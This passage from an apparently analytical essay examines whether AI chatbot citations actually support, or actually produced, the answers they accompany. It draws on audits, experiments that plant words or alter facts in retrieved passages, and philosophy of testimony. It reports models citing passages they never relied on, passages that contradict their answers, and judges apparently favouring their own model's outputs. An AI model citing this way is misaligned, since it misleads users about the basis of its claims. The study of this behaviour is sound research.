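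Auditors often use a large language model as the judge instead. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided the worst failures, with scores between 0.73 and 0.92, but it cost about a hundred times as much and gave no usable score for 15 percent of the statements. Ding and colleagues also had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 statements as supported or unsupported. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models scored 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with people. The models agreed most closely on answers from search engines, but their labels for those answers still differed noticeably from the human judges' labels.

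Two models that agree may therefore share a mistake, so a second automated judge is a weak check on the first. But the human labels may also be unreliable. On the experts' questions, where Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 matched people only about 60 percent of the time, the other eight scorers also did poorly. Ding and colleagues call that collection underspecified, and people may have disagreed about what counted as support.

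Judges may also be more lenient toward some models than others. In *OpenBioRQ*, GLM was stricter overall than Claude Opus, judging 15.9 percent of the real citations unsupported, compared with 10.6 percent for Opus. But on the 97 citations from GLM-5.1, GLM was more lenient, judging 57 percent unsupported, compared with 65 percent for Opus. With so few citations, this may be chance, but it is consistent with a model favoring its own work.

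An automatic checker can misjudge individual claims and still give a roughly accurate overall rate. In *GANDR* (2026), two annotators with legal training labeled 148 claims from AI-generated legal answers without seeing the checker's verdicts. About 80 percent of the claims that the checker flagged did need attention, and it caught about 88 percent of those that needed it. These figures imply that it flagged roughly 9 percent more claims than the annotators did. Its false alarms and misses largely cancelled out in the total, but that doesn't help a user who wants to know about one particular citation.

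The annotators also labeled the claims as the checker had divided them. If the checker dropped a claim when splitting up an answer, nobody judged that claim, so the checker may have missed more than the 88 percent figure suggests.

Checkers can also seem reliable because their test was too easy. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* paired claims with the wrong passages from the same paper and set a checker's threshold to catch 90 percent of these mismatches. At the same threshold, the checker caught only 37 percent of the unsupported claims that people had identified in a separate collection. These claims looked much more like supported ones than the artificial mismatches did. An audit using this checker could miss most of the citations that would fool a reader.

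### Quotation errors in medical journals

People also cite sources that don't support their statements. Medical researchers call this a quotation error, even when the author hasn't quoted any words. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies that compared statements in published papers with the cited sources. They estimated that about 25 percent of references involved some error and about 12 percent a major one. In 2025 the same two researchers analysed 46 studies and estimated lower rates, about 17 percent for all errors and 8 percent for major ones. The drop doesn't by itself show that authors became more careful, because the two analyses covered different sets of studies.

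In the earlier analysis, authors mostly went wrong by citing a paper for something it didn't establish. Less than a sixth of the problems were references to papers that were only passing on someone else's finding, as when Ben cites Anna for something she had only heard from the manufacturer.

So a reader of a medical journal can't assume that every reference supports its sentence, and it would be unreasonable to reject a chatbot's citations merely because some fail. But the models in the audits above mostly did worse than the journal authors. Even in the best result in *Cited but Not Verified*, 23 percent of citations lacked support, and for most of the proprietary models the figure was more than 40 percent.

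I don't think we can tell from these figures how much worse the models are. Unlike the deep research reports, the journal papers had been peer reviewed and edited. People compared the papers with their references, while an automated judge that may have seen only part of each page checked the reports. The human figures are also closer to precision than to recall, since they cover the references authors chose to give and not the statements they left uncited.

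The result also depends on how we treat partial support. The judges in *OpenBioRQ* found no support for 11 to 16 percent of citations, which isn't far from the 8 to 12 percent rate of major errors in medical journals. But if we also count partly supported claims as errors, the models fail about 63 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 25 percent for journal authors when minor quotation errors are included. Neither comparison is quite right, because an author's minor error in a number may be less serious than a claim that goes well beyond its source. A fairer test would have people and models answer the same questions, and have judges check the answers against the full sources without knowing who wrote them.

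## Citations to sources that the answer did not come from

Carol opens the manufacturer's leaflet and finds the warning about alcohol as Ben described it. But Ben has never read the leaflet. He has believed since his student days that the sleeping tablet is unsafe with alcohol, and he guessed that the leaflet would include a warning.

Carol can't discover this by reading the leaflet more carefully. A chatbot's user has the same difficulty, because a page can confirm an answer that didn't come from it.

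### Correct, faithful and post-rationalised citations

Researchers have often called a citation faithful when they meant only that the source supports the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim. They call it faithful only if the system also retrieved that document and the document had a causal influence on the claim.

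Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document reads "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model produces "Berlin" from parametric memory and then cites the first document because it agrees, the citation is correct but post-rationalised. The model might also cite the nightlife document just because "Berlin" appears in it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalised too, but a reader who opened the document would see only that it doesn't support the answer.

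An answer doesn't show which documents influenced it, so researchers have to change the documents and see what happens. Wallat and colleagues suggest two tests. If a citation is faithful, adding an irrelevant document should not change it, and changing the relevant fact in the cited document should affect the answer or how the model reaches it.

### Planting words in an unrelated document

Wallat and colleagues ran the first of these tests on Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then copied a short phrase from its answer, added it to a passage that didn't support the answer, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's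 1974 State of the Union address. The model repeated its answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the two it had cited before.

The model cited 12 percent of the altered passages that the researchers had picked at random, 57 percent of those it had judged relevant but left uncited, and 55 percent of those it had already cited for something else.

The highest figure is the share of planted passages that the model cited, though the paper's abstract presents it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. It therefore doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised, and the two original citations for Carl Weathers may have been faithful. The percentages also leave out the roughly one-third of cases in which the copied phrase didn't reappear in the new answer. If we count those as cases where the model ignored the planted words, the three rates fall to about 9, 39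 and 35 percent.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared the results with runs that had no planted words. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original citation. In one answer, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

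This happened for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9 percent on a fourth set that used other web pages. It almost never happened without the planted words, so they must have caused it. But Khan and Bhuyan point out that the model may have been following its instructions too literally, since their prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and the changed cartoon passage did contain the words of the answer. Even so, a reader who followed the citation would find similar words rather than the source of the answer.

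Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None of the agents followed the planted words measurably less often than the original model, and one followed them slightly more often on one set of questions. This isn't surprising, because an agent could earn the full reward for a correct answer regardless of which passage it cited. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. However, it gave the agents fixed passages, and they might behave differently when they run their own searches.

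### Changing a fact and asking again

Abbas and colleagues changed the facts in the passages. Qwen2.5-7B first answered that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037, a year that also appeared in the passages. Their software replaced 1037 with 1866 throughout the passages, including the titles, and asked again. If the model had answered 1866, they would have concluded that it took the year from the passages. The model answered 1037 again and cited passages that now gave 1866, so they classified the claim as coming from parametric memory.

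When asked about the first iPhone, the same model did follow the altered passages and replied that the phone came out on June 29, 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was absurd. The researchers excluded cases where the original value also appeared in the question, which they couldn't change, and cases where the new answer contained neither the original nor the altered value.

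They ran this test on six open models, with 800 questions for each. The table shows how many of the decided claims came from memory and how often each kind of claim had a citation.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Other claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27 of 417 (6.5%) | 44% | 53% |
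| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 38 of 456 (8.3%) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 35 of 426 (8.2%) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 56 of 420 (13.3%) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 70 of 446 (15.7%) | 94% | 98% |

The two smallest models often gave no citations. The other four cited sources for claims from memory about as often as for claims from the passages, so a user can't tell the two apart by looking for missing citations.

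The rates depend heavily on how far the researchers moved a date, which was normally 18 to 40 years. When they moved it by only two to five years, the rate fell from 8.2 to 4.6 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 13.3 to 8.5 percent for the 14-billion one. When they moved it by more than a century, the rates rose to 16.3 and 17.6 percent. The small changes probably give the fairest picture, because a model has good reason to reject an implausible date, such as 1967 for an iPhone. An early version of the test left the original year visible to the model in passage titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved most of the rates.

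The test shows whether the model follows its memory or the passage when the two conflict. In the original run they agreed, so either could have produced the answer. The 7-billion-parameter model could give the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of those. We don't know whether it had used the original passages for those 191 claims, because it could have answered from memory. It might also have used a passage in the original run and still rejected the altered version. So the true share of post-rationalised citations could be higher or lower than the rates in the table.

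Abbas and colleagues also tested whether four programs that check if a cited passage supports a claim could pick out the claims a model had made from memory. The programs did about as well as chance. The researchers say this failure is structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the checker finds support.

That argument can't explain this result, although it is a good one about ordinary post-rationalised citations, which even a perfect support checker would approve. Here the checkers read the altered passages and failed to detect that these no longer agreed with the remembered answers. For example, one sentence gave the year as 1037 but cited a passage that gave it as 1866. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter model's citations, none of the passages cited for the 35 remembered claims contained the claimed value, yet the checker gave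 those claims a higher average support score than the others.

A better method compared the probability of the disputed word with and without the passages. It still wasn't accurate enough to use, since at best 45 percent of the claims it flagged came from memory. It mostly detected what the model could have answered without the passages, and as the 191 claims show, a model can know something and still follow the passage.

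### How one small model decides to cite

To trace citations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to matching names, as in the Kampala example, van Dort and Heuss ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an unrelated one. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other to see which ones switched the citation on or off.

The matching began in the early layers. Copying the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. Many later components also contributed, and disrupting just one could remove more than 60 percent of the tendency to cite.

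The researchers could also change how often the model cited sources while hardly changing its answers. Strengthening the relevant components by 20 percent restored more than 90 percent of missing citations, and weakening them removed nine of 13 unwarranted ones. We would expect this if the model cites by matching names rather than by keeping track of how it reached its answer.

Matching names is somewhat useful, since a document that mentions Uganda is more likely to help with a question about Uganda. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer itself, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. There may be some overlap, because strengthening the same components also raised the share of correct answers from 55 to 64 percent on harder questions that required several documents.

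### From small models to leading ones

No one seems to have published a test like the Seljuk Empire one on the current Claude, GPT or Gemini models. Abbas and colleagues explain that closed models don't provide the word probabilities their method requires, but only their detectors need those. Anyone who can give a model passages can run the test by changing a date in them and asking again.

There is some reason to expect higher rates in larger models, which remember more. The rate rose with size among the Qwen models. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend when models summarized pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. One version agreed with what the model would otherwise say, and the other contradicted it. Llama-3.1 faithfully summarized fewer of the contradicting versions, and the gap grew from 7 percentage points at 8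 billion parameters to 26 at 70 billion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 32 points and faithfully summarized 67 percent of the contradicting versions.

But larger models may also disagree more openly. When the passages falsely dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the largest Qwen model repeated the date but added that it looked like an error. It raised such objections in about a quarter of its records, while the smaller Qwen models almost never did. Claude's failures in the summary test were often open too. On the most sensitive subjects, it refused to summarize 47 percent of the contradicting documents and silently reversed the claim in only 1 percent. A user who reads an objection or a refusal isn't misled about where the answer came from.

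*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) gives clearer evidence that a recent commercial model can rely on its sources. The study used 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for. Without searching, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, gave the current answer to 23 percent of the open questions. With its usual web search, 93.5 percent of the answers it gave were right. It can't have remembered most of those answers from training, so most of them must have come from the search results.

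However, a model has little choice but to rely on the retrieved documents when a question is about recent changes. We would expect post-rationalised citations when it can answer from memory, as with a question about the Seljuk Empire. The experiments on small models show that a model can answer from memory and cite a source as if it had used it, but they don't measure how often the leading models do so.

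### Does deferral require reliance?

Deferring to a source requires relying on it, and a model that gives a post-rationalised citation didn't rely on the source it cites. The model therefore hasn't deferred to that source, however well the source supports the claim.

The first premise is the weak point. Anna, the pharmacist, is writing a handout for patients. She has known since university that the tablet and alcohol together can slow breathing dangerously, but she can't remember who taught her. She looks for a reference, finds the same claim in a trial report, reads the report and cites it. If a doctor questions the handout, Anna can send him to the researchers who made the claim and ought to defend it.

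Scholars often do this. In Small Pond Science's *How often are you cited correctly?* (2018), a scientist admits that he often knows who made a finding and then looks for the paper to cite. Anna doesn't remember whose finding it was, but it would still be harsh to say that she only pretends to defer. She can apparently defer on Brandom's account but not on Goldberg's, like the woman at dinner who had first heard about the tablet from her mother.

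If relying on a source means having first learned the claim from it, the premise looks too strong. But Anna depends on the report in another way. If it had found that the tablet was harmless with alcohol, she wouldn't have cited it for the opposite claim, and she might have reconsidered the handout. Ben would have cited the leaflet whatever was in it, because he never looked at it. Neither learned about the danger from the source they cite, but Anna has a reason to say that her source supports her, and Ben was only lucky that his did.

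This suggests a weaker requirement, that the speaker would not have cited the source for the claim if the source had said something else. Anna meets it and Ben doesn't. Ben's citation does give Carol someone to ask, and the manufacturer will defend the warning if she does. But Ben still has to answer for attributing the warning to the manufacturer, which he had no grounds to do.

The model that answered 1037 fails the weaker requirement too. It had good reason to ignore passages that placed the start of the Seljuk Empire in 1866, and Anna would also have ignored them. But she would then have looked for another source or admitted that her sources disagreed with her. The model still cited the passages that contradicted its answer. Khan and Bhuyan's model failed differently. It cited a cartoon summary because four words matched, even though the summary didn't support its answer.

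Other citations do better under the weaker requirement. If a model already knows a date but would have changed its answer had the passage given another, its citation responds to what the source says, even if we can't tell whether the passage influenced the original answer. The same is true of some systems that look for sources only after writing the answer. If such a system drops every page that fails to support its sentence, it does roughly what Anna did, although Wallat and colleagues consider citations found this way unfaithful by design. The system is only as good as its check, and a checker that can't tell 1037 from 1866 would do much worse than Anna.

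Anna would still mislead patients if she let them think she had learned about the danger from the report. She could avoid this by writing that she learned it at university and that the report confirms it. Wallat and colleagues propose that language models could do something similar by leaving statements from memory uncited or naming "model memory" as the source. This would be more honest, but it requires identifying which statements came from memory, and the detectors that Abbas and colleagues tested can't yet do that reliably.

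### Does the source still count as evidence?

Abbas and colleagues also object that a post-rationalised citation, where the passage agrees with the claim but didn't produce it, directs the reader to "evidence lacking confirmatory power". If they are right, Carol would learn nothing useful from the leaflet once she found out Ben hadn't used it.

That can't be right in general, because the manufacturer's warning is just as good a reason to avoid alcohol whether Ben read it, guessed it or had never heard of it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative attributions, which help to check an answer, from contributive ones, which help to trace its origin. A post-rationalised citation fails only as a contributive attribution.

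A cited source can even give Carol more support for a claim when the claim didn't come from it. If Ben learned the warning somewhere other than the leaflet, she has two sources that agree, whereas if he copied it from the leaflet, his saying it adds no further evidence.

A system creates a real problem, though, when it looks only for sources that agree with it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, 90 percent of the relevant pages give the right one, and a model's memory is right 70 percent of the time. A model that repeats the answer from a randomly chosen page is right 90 percent of the time. A model that starts from memory and searches until it finds a page that agrees is right only 70 percent of the time, because it can find such a page even when it is wrong. But if it checks only one random page and that page matches its memory, the answer is about 95 percent likely to be right,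 provided that the memory and the page are independent.

The user would see the same answer and the same kind of link each time. The last figure is probably too optimistic, because models learn from many of the same pages that they later retrieve. Selection matters less when there is only one obvious source. For example, a tablet has one official leaflet, so a system can't search for another that supports its answer.

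Walters and colleagues describe a case that looks like selective searching. On August 8, 2026, they asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. The model searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name and title, received 18 results and opened none. It then confirmed the claim and linked to an outdated article on the company's site. A search for the company's current chief executive, without a name, might have turned up Lores.

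### People who cite papers they haven't read

Scholars sometimes cite as carelessly as Ben. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury tried to estimate how often by studying misprints in 4,300 citations to a famous physics paper from 1973. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people are unlikely to mistype a page number in the same way, so most of the repeated errors must have come from authors copying one another's references.

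If the first author to make each mistake had read the paper, and nobody who repeated the mistake had, then 45 of the 196 authors, or 23 percent, had read it. Versions of the calculation that also let people add new mistakes when copying a reference gave 22 and 17 percent. Simkin and Roychowdhury settled on about 20 percent.

Princeton CITP's *Sloppy Science* objects that people can read a paper and still copy its citation details from somewhere else. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that this was probably rare, at least before the internet, when copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original. They also count anyone who took the reference from a reliable database as a reader, which could make their estimate too high. According to a 2003 newsletter from the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), a physicist who had studied citation statistics put the figure at 50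 percent. The misprints are better evidence of copying than of not reading, and in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* the same two researchers state their conclusion in terms of copying, estimating that authors copy 70 to 90 percent of citations from other papers' reference lists.

The method also works only for famous papers, because citations to other papers contain too few misprints. Physicists are most likely to know the results of famous papers already from lectures and textbooks, just as a language model is most likely to remember facts that appear often in its training data.

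Research agents don't open most of the pages they cite. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, counted how many of the cited pages the agents opened while writing reports. On one set of research questions, GPT-5.6 Sol opened 28 percent of the pages it cited, Luna 19 percent, Claude Sonnet 5 about 2 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 about 1 percent.

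The models may still have known something about the other pages. Luna's search tool gave it excerpts, typically about 585 characters long. Anthropic's tool encrypts the page content it returns, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the Claude models had seen. An agent that cites from excerpts is more like a scientist who has read only a paper's abstract, and Small Pond Science notes that abstracts sometimes oversell the paper.

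Reading more seems to help. Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited and told them not to claim more than the evidence supported. The share of conclusions that clearly overstated the evidence fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Providing only the full text or only the instruction helped much less.

A physicist who copies a reference has usually taken the claim from a review article, whose author may have read the original. She should cite the review instead, and if asked, she can probably say where she found the claim. An answer that a language model produces from its weights may also derive from the page it cites, since the training data could have included that page or others that repeated it. But the weights keep no record of whether it did, and researchers can't trace the answer the way they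 can trace copied references through repeated misprints.

The physicist and the model could both meet the weaker requirement without changing how they learned the claim. They would have to open the source before citing it, and omit the citation if the source did not support the claim.

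## Whether a challenge ever reaches someone who can answer it

Suppose Ben has now read the manufacturer's leaflet and reports its warning about alcohol correctly. Even then, he passes on the duty to defend the warning only if Carol can take her doubts to someone who will respond. This can fail because Carol never asks, or because she asks and finds that nobody will defend the source.

### Trust in answers with citations

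People seem to trust an answer more when it has a citation, even if the citation has nothing to do with the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online and had each ask a GPT-4-based chatbot ten questions of their own. Depending on the group, the answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants got links that a Google search had found for the answer, while others got links picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared only as a number, and participants could hover over it to see the web address. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

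Ding, Facciani and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10 percent. Until they hovered, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one. The difference in trust between random and relevant citations therefore presumably came from the few people who looked, some of whom may also have become warier of later answers. When participants checked a random citation, their average rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations. That gap could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that a random citation still raised ratings once someone had checked it.

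Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. They chose when to check, so this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. The researchers' theory, based on the philosopher Annette Baier's work, is that people monitor those they already distrust. The effect of having citations is better established, because participants were randomly assigned to receive them. However, one of the main tests treated about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave about ten, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

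Even the relevant links came from a search run after GPT-4 had written its answer. The citations in the experiment raised trust even though none of them showed where an answer came from.

### How often people open the links

Hovering over a citation number takes less effort than opening the cited page. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated answer above the ordinary results, they clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1 percent of visits.

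Pew counted only the first three sources in each overview, so it missed some clicks. But when a link appeared in both the overview and the ordinary results, Pew credited any click on it to the overview. If users regularly checked sources, Pew's count would probably still have shown it.

People also clicked on ordinary results less often when there was an overview, in 8 percent of visits compared with 15 percent. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found that the difference remained after accounting for the wording of the search and each person's habits. A later experiment shows that the overviews are at least partly responsible. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) used a browser extension to remove the overviews for some randomly chosen users. Agarwal and Sen report in an article for ProMarket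 that an overview reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 percent.

In August 2026, 59 percent of American adults said they often or extremely often came across AI summaries in search results, up from 45 percent a year earlier (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*).

Chatbot users don't open many pages either. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) finds that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1 percent of Google searches. A session can include several questions, so the gap per question is probably wider. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate. Even so, the highest click rate, for ChatGPT, was about 12 percent. The students were still satisfied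 with most of the answers.

An unopened link does not always mean that a challenge failed to reach someone who could answer it. A reader who looks up the date of a football match and gets a plausible answer may have no doubts about it. Others may doubt the answer but run another search instead of opening the cited page.

### Deferral that nobody follows up

On Brandom's account, a claim stands until somebody challenges it, so if nobody opens the link beside a chatbot's sentence, the citation has no demand for reasons to meet. The link offers support before anyone has asked for it. Similarly, the woman at dinner didn't fail to defer just because her friend didn't fetch the leaflet.

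But Brandom also describes an assertion as an offer to pick up the check. Someone can make that offer in good faith and never have to pay, as long as they could have paid. Similarly, an unopened link can back a claim if it leads to a leaflet that contains the warning. If it leads to an irrelevant page, the claim stands only because nobody has looked.

Default entitlement is a sensible rule as long as people challenge claims when they have reason to. A decorative citation weakens that safeguard if it makes readers more trusting without giving them a better reason to trust. The experiment measured trust, not willingness to challenge, but people who trust an answer more are presumably less likely to question it. Ben could have the same effect by mentioning a pharmacist he had never spoken to, but he would be taking a bigger risk, because Carol might know the pharmacist and would remember who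 had misled her.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu and Iqbal (2026) split overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11 percent of them. If 1,000 people read an overview that contains one such claim and cites eight pages, ten will open a cited page at the rate Pew measured. If those ten choose evenly among the eight pages, one or two will open the page that was supposed to support the claim.

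One or two readers could be enough if the others learned what they found. A newspaper can print a correction after a single letter, and when Anna withdraws her remark about the tablet, everyone who relied on it loses the right to cite her for it. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so a user who finds an empty citation is usually the only one who does. They can complain to the company, but the next user won't see the complaint.

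### Pages written by language models

Some answers cite no source, so the reader has no one to ask. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 of them cited none. Overviews were more likely to lack sources when the question was long, complex or risky, which is when a patient would most want someone to question.

Other answers cite pages that a language model wrote. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The four systems cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted the text of 19,154 and checked it with Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. Pangram classified about 16 percent of the pages as probably AI-generated. The share was 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent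 for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure may be too low, because it matches a calculation that includes pages whose text the researchers never obtained.

Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 by recent models. It did worse on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If all of them were AI-generated, it missed about 31 percent. Allaham and Diakopoulos therefore treat 16 percent as a lower bound. However, they couldn't establish how much of the work on a flagged page a person had done, since someone might write an article and have a model tidy the prose.

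The evidence is mixed on whether these systems favor poor sources. Xu and Iqbal found that the websites cited in AI Overviews were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results beside them. According to *User First Intelligence* (2026), Kakimov and colleagues found that overviews on health, money and similar subjects cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even after accounting for search rank. Both findings could be true, since credible websites also publish AI-generated text. The pages that Pangram flagged as AI-generated included some on PubMed Central and on a United Nations climate site.

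Answerability depends less on who wrote the words than on whether anyone will defend them. If the manufacturer drafts its leaflet with a language model, checks the draft and publishes it under its own name, Carol can still write to the manufacturer. So we can't read the 16 percent as the share of citations that fail the condition. Readers can't easily tell whether anyone has checked a page. Allaham and Diakopoulos looked through 200 of the flagged pages for a statement that the publisher had used AI, and found none.

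### An answer that cites another model's page

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to wait after a glass of wine before taking a sleeping tablet. The chatbot answers that four hours is enough and cites a page on a sleep advice website. The user doubts this and opens the page, which also gives four hours, under the byline "Editorial Team". A second language model wrote the page, and the site's owner published it along with several hundred others without reading it.

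The user emails the site. If the owner replies, asks a pharmacist about the figure, and then defends or withdraws it, the challenge has reached someone who can answer it. The owner is responsible for the claim because they published it, regardless of who or what wrote it.

But suppose the email goes unanswered. The page links to the manufacturer's leaflet, so the user asks the manufacturer. According to the leaflet, patients shouldn't drink at all while taking the tablet, and the manufacturer replies that it has never said anything about four hours. The user has followed two citations to a company that answers challenges, but the company didn't make this claim. The figure first appeared in the second model's text. Unless the site's owner accepts responsibility for it, the user has no one left to ask for reasons, leaving aside for now whether a model could give them.

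The page might instead cite another generated article, which repeats a claim a chatbot produced the year before. Then the user could go from page to page indefinitely, as Carol would if Ben and Anna each named the other.

The chatbot's citation could pass every earlier test. The page exists, it gives the figure as four hours, and the chatbot may have taken the figure from it. An audit that checks whether cited pages support the chatbot's claims would count this citation as a success.

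Responsibility can be unclear even when a publisher is candid. In the study by Allaham and Diakopoulos, Pangram flagged 28 cited pages from factually.co, whose homepage describes the site as an "AI-powered research tool" and says that "Accuracy is hard." That notice warns readers to be careful, but it doesn't tell them whether anyone will defend a particular claim, and a user who sees only the chatbot's answer won't see the notice.

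### Anonymous and community pages

Human authors can be just as hard to reach. In Pew Research Center's data, AI summaries cited Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit most often, and these sites together supplied 15 percent of the sources. Many people who write on Wikipedia and Reddit use pseudonyms, and some stopped visiting years ago.

Boyd thinks social media is distinctive because other users help decide what readers see and believe. He doesn't think anonymity makes online testimony special, since people also read books by authors they know nothing about. He compares social media to a communal library, where members may expect one another to return books in good condition and can complain if someone doesn't. In his example, members of a forum about space exploration know that their endorsements affect what others believe, so they have a duty to endorse good information and perhaps to discredit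 false claims. If a false claim spreads, they share the blame with the person who posted it.

On this view, other people may still be able to answer a challenge after the author has left. A reader who doubts a post about the tablet can reply to it, and another member may defend or correct the claim. On Wikipedia, an editor can request a source for a sentence that someone else added ten years ago, or delete it. A busy forum with pseudonymous members may therefore satisfy the answerability condition better than the sleep advice website, which gives a company name but has nobody answering email.

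As noted earlier, it is doubtful whether people who only press "like" owe anyone a defense. Members who argue for a claim in the replies are a better example for Boyd, because they have made assertions of their own.

A chatbot's paraphrase can hide all of this. The baseball fan in Boyd's main example can see how many people liked the post about the Blue Jays, but someone who gets the same claim from a chatbot sees only a sentence and a link. If the most popular reply to a post about the tablet is "Please don't do this, it put my brother in hospital", the forum works as Boyd wants, but a chatbot that uses only the post doesn't show its user the warning.

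Boyd also bases the right to complain on people's reliance on one another, and a chatbot's user may never visit the forum or contribute to it. Some users may follow the links and join in, though. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites a study that found AI Overviews increased activity in the Reddit communities they can cite.

### Whether a web author addresses the chatbot's user

In *The epistemic significance of address*, McMyler allows only the people a speaker addresses to pass challenges back to the speaker. Even a named author who answers every email might therefore object that a question came from someone they had not addressed. It is unclear whether someone who publishes a web page addresses a person who reads only a model's paraphrase of it.

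There is a good case that people who publish on the open web should expect questions from readers who find their claims through a chatbot, since they usually write for anyone who finds the page, as book authors do. Some now write for chatbots too. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the growth of generative engine optimization, the practice of writing pages so that AI systems will find and cite them. A company that does this has little reason to object when readers of the resulting answers bring it their questions.

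Other publishers have at least been able to refuse since August 31, 2026, when Google began letting any website leave its AI Overviews without losing its place in ordinary search results. Liu looked at 14,871 sites that seemed the most likely to leave because they already blocked some AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A week after the change, more than 99.5 percent of them were still appearing as sources in AI Overviews, and by mid-November there was still no sign that sites were withdrawing.

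Staying in the overviews is weak evidence that a site's owner is willing to answer for them. A site that leaves loses the visits its citations bring and may lose its place to a competitor, so its owner might stay for the traffic and still refuse to defend a model's summary.

The case against starts from McMyler's definition, which requires a speaker to intend that addressees believe they are meant to understand. An author can have that intention toward everyone who reads the page, but a person who has seen only the paraphrase hasn't read the author's words. Generative engine optimization doesn't always help, because a company may want a chatbot's users to believe a claim without noticing where it came from. The company then doesn't intend them to recognise that it is speaking to them.

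The paraphrase can also change the audience. Suppose a page for hospital nurses says that a patient may take a second tablet during the night, because the nurses will be monitoring the patient's breathing. A chatbot cites the page and tells someone at home that a second tablet is safe. If that person asks the author to defend the advice, the author can fairly reply that it was never meant for people at home.

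McMyler's restriction seems too strict for a page written for the general public. If a chatbot accurately reports the manufacturer's warning, it would be odd for the manufacturer to refuse to discuss it with a user who hadn't opened the leaflet, just as it would be odd to forbid Brad to cite the professor whose French announcement he overheard. The restriction is more plausible when the author wrote for a narrower group or the model has altered the claim.

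On McMyler's view, opening the link matters in practice because a user who reads a public page becomes one of the people its author addresses. Pew's figures suggest that very few users open it. The rest would have to take their challenge to the chatbot first, as Carol takes hers to Ben before he sends her to Anna.

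## Whether a language model can hold a burden that it could pass on

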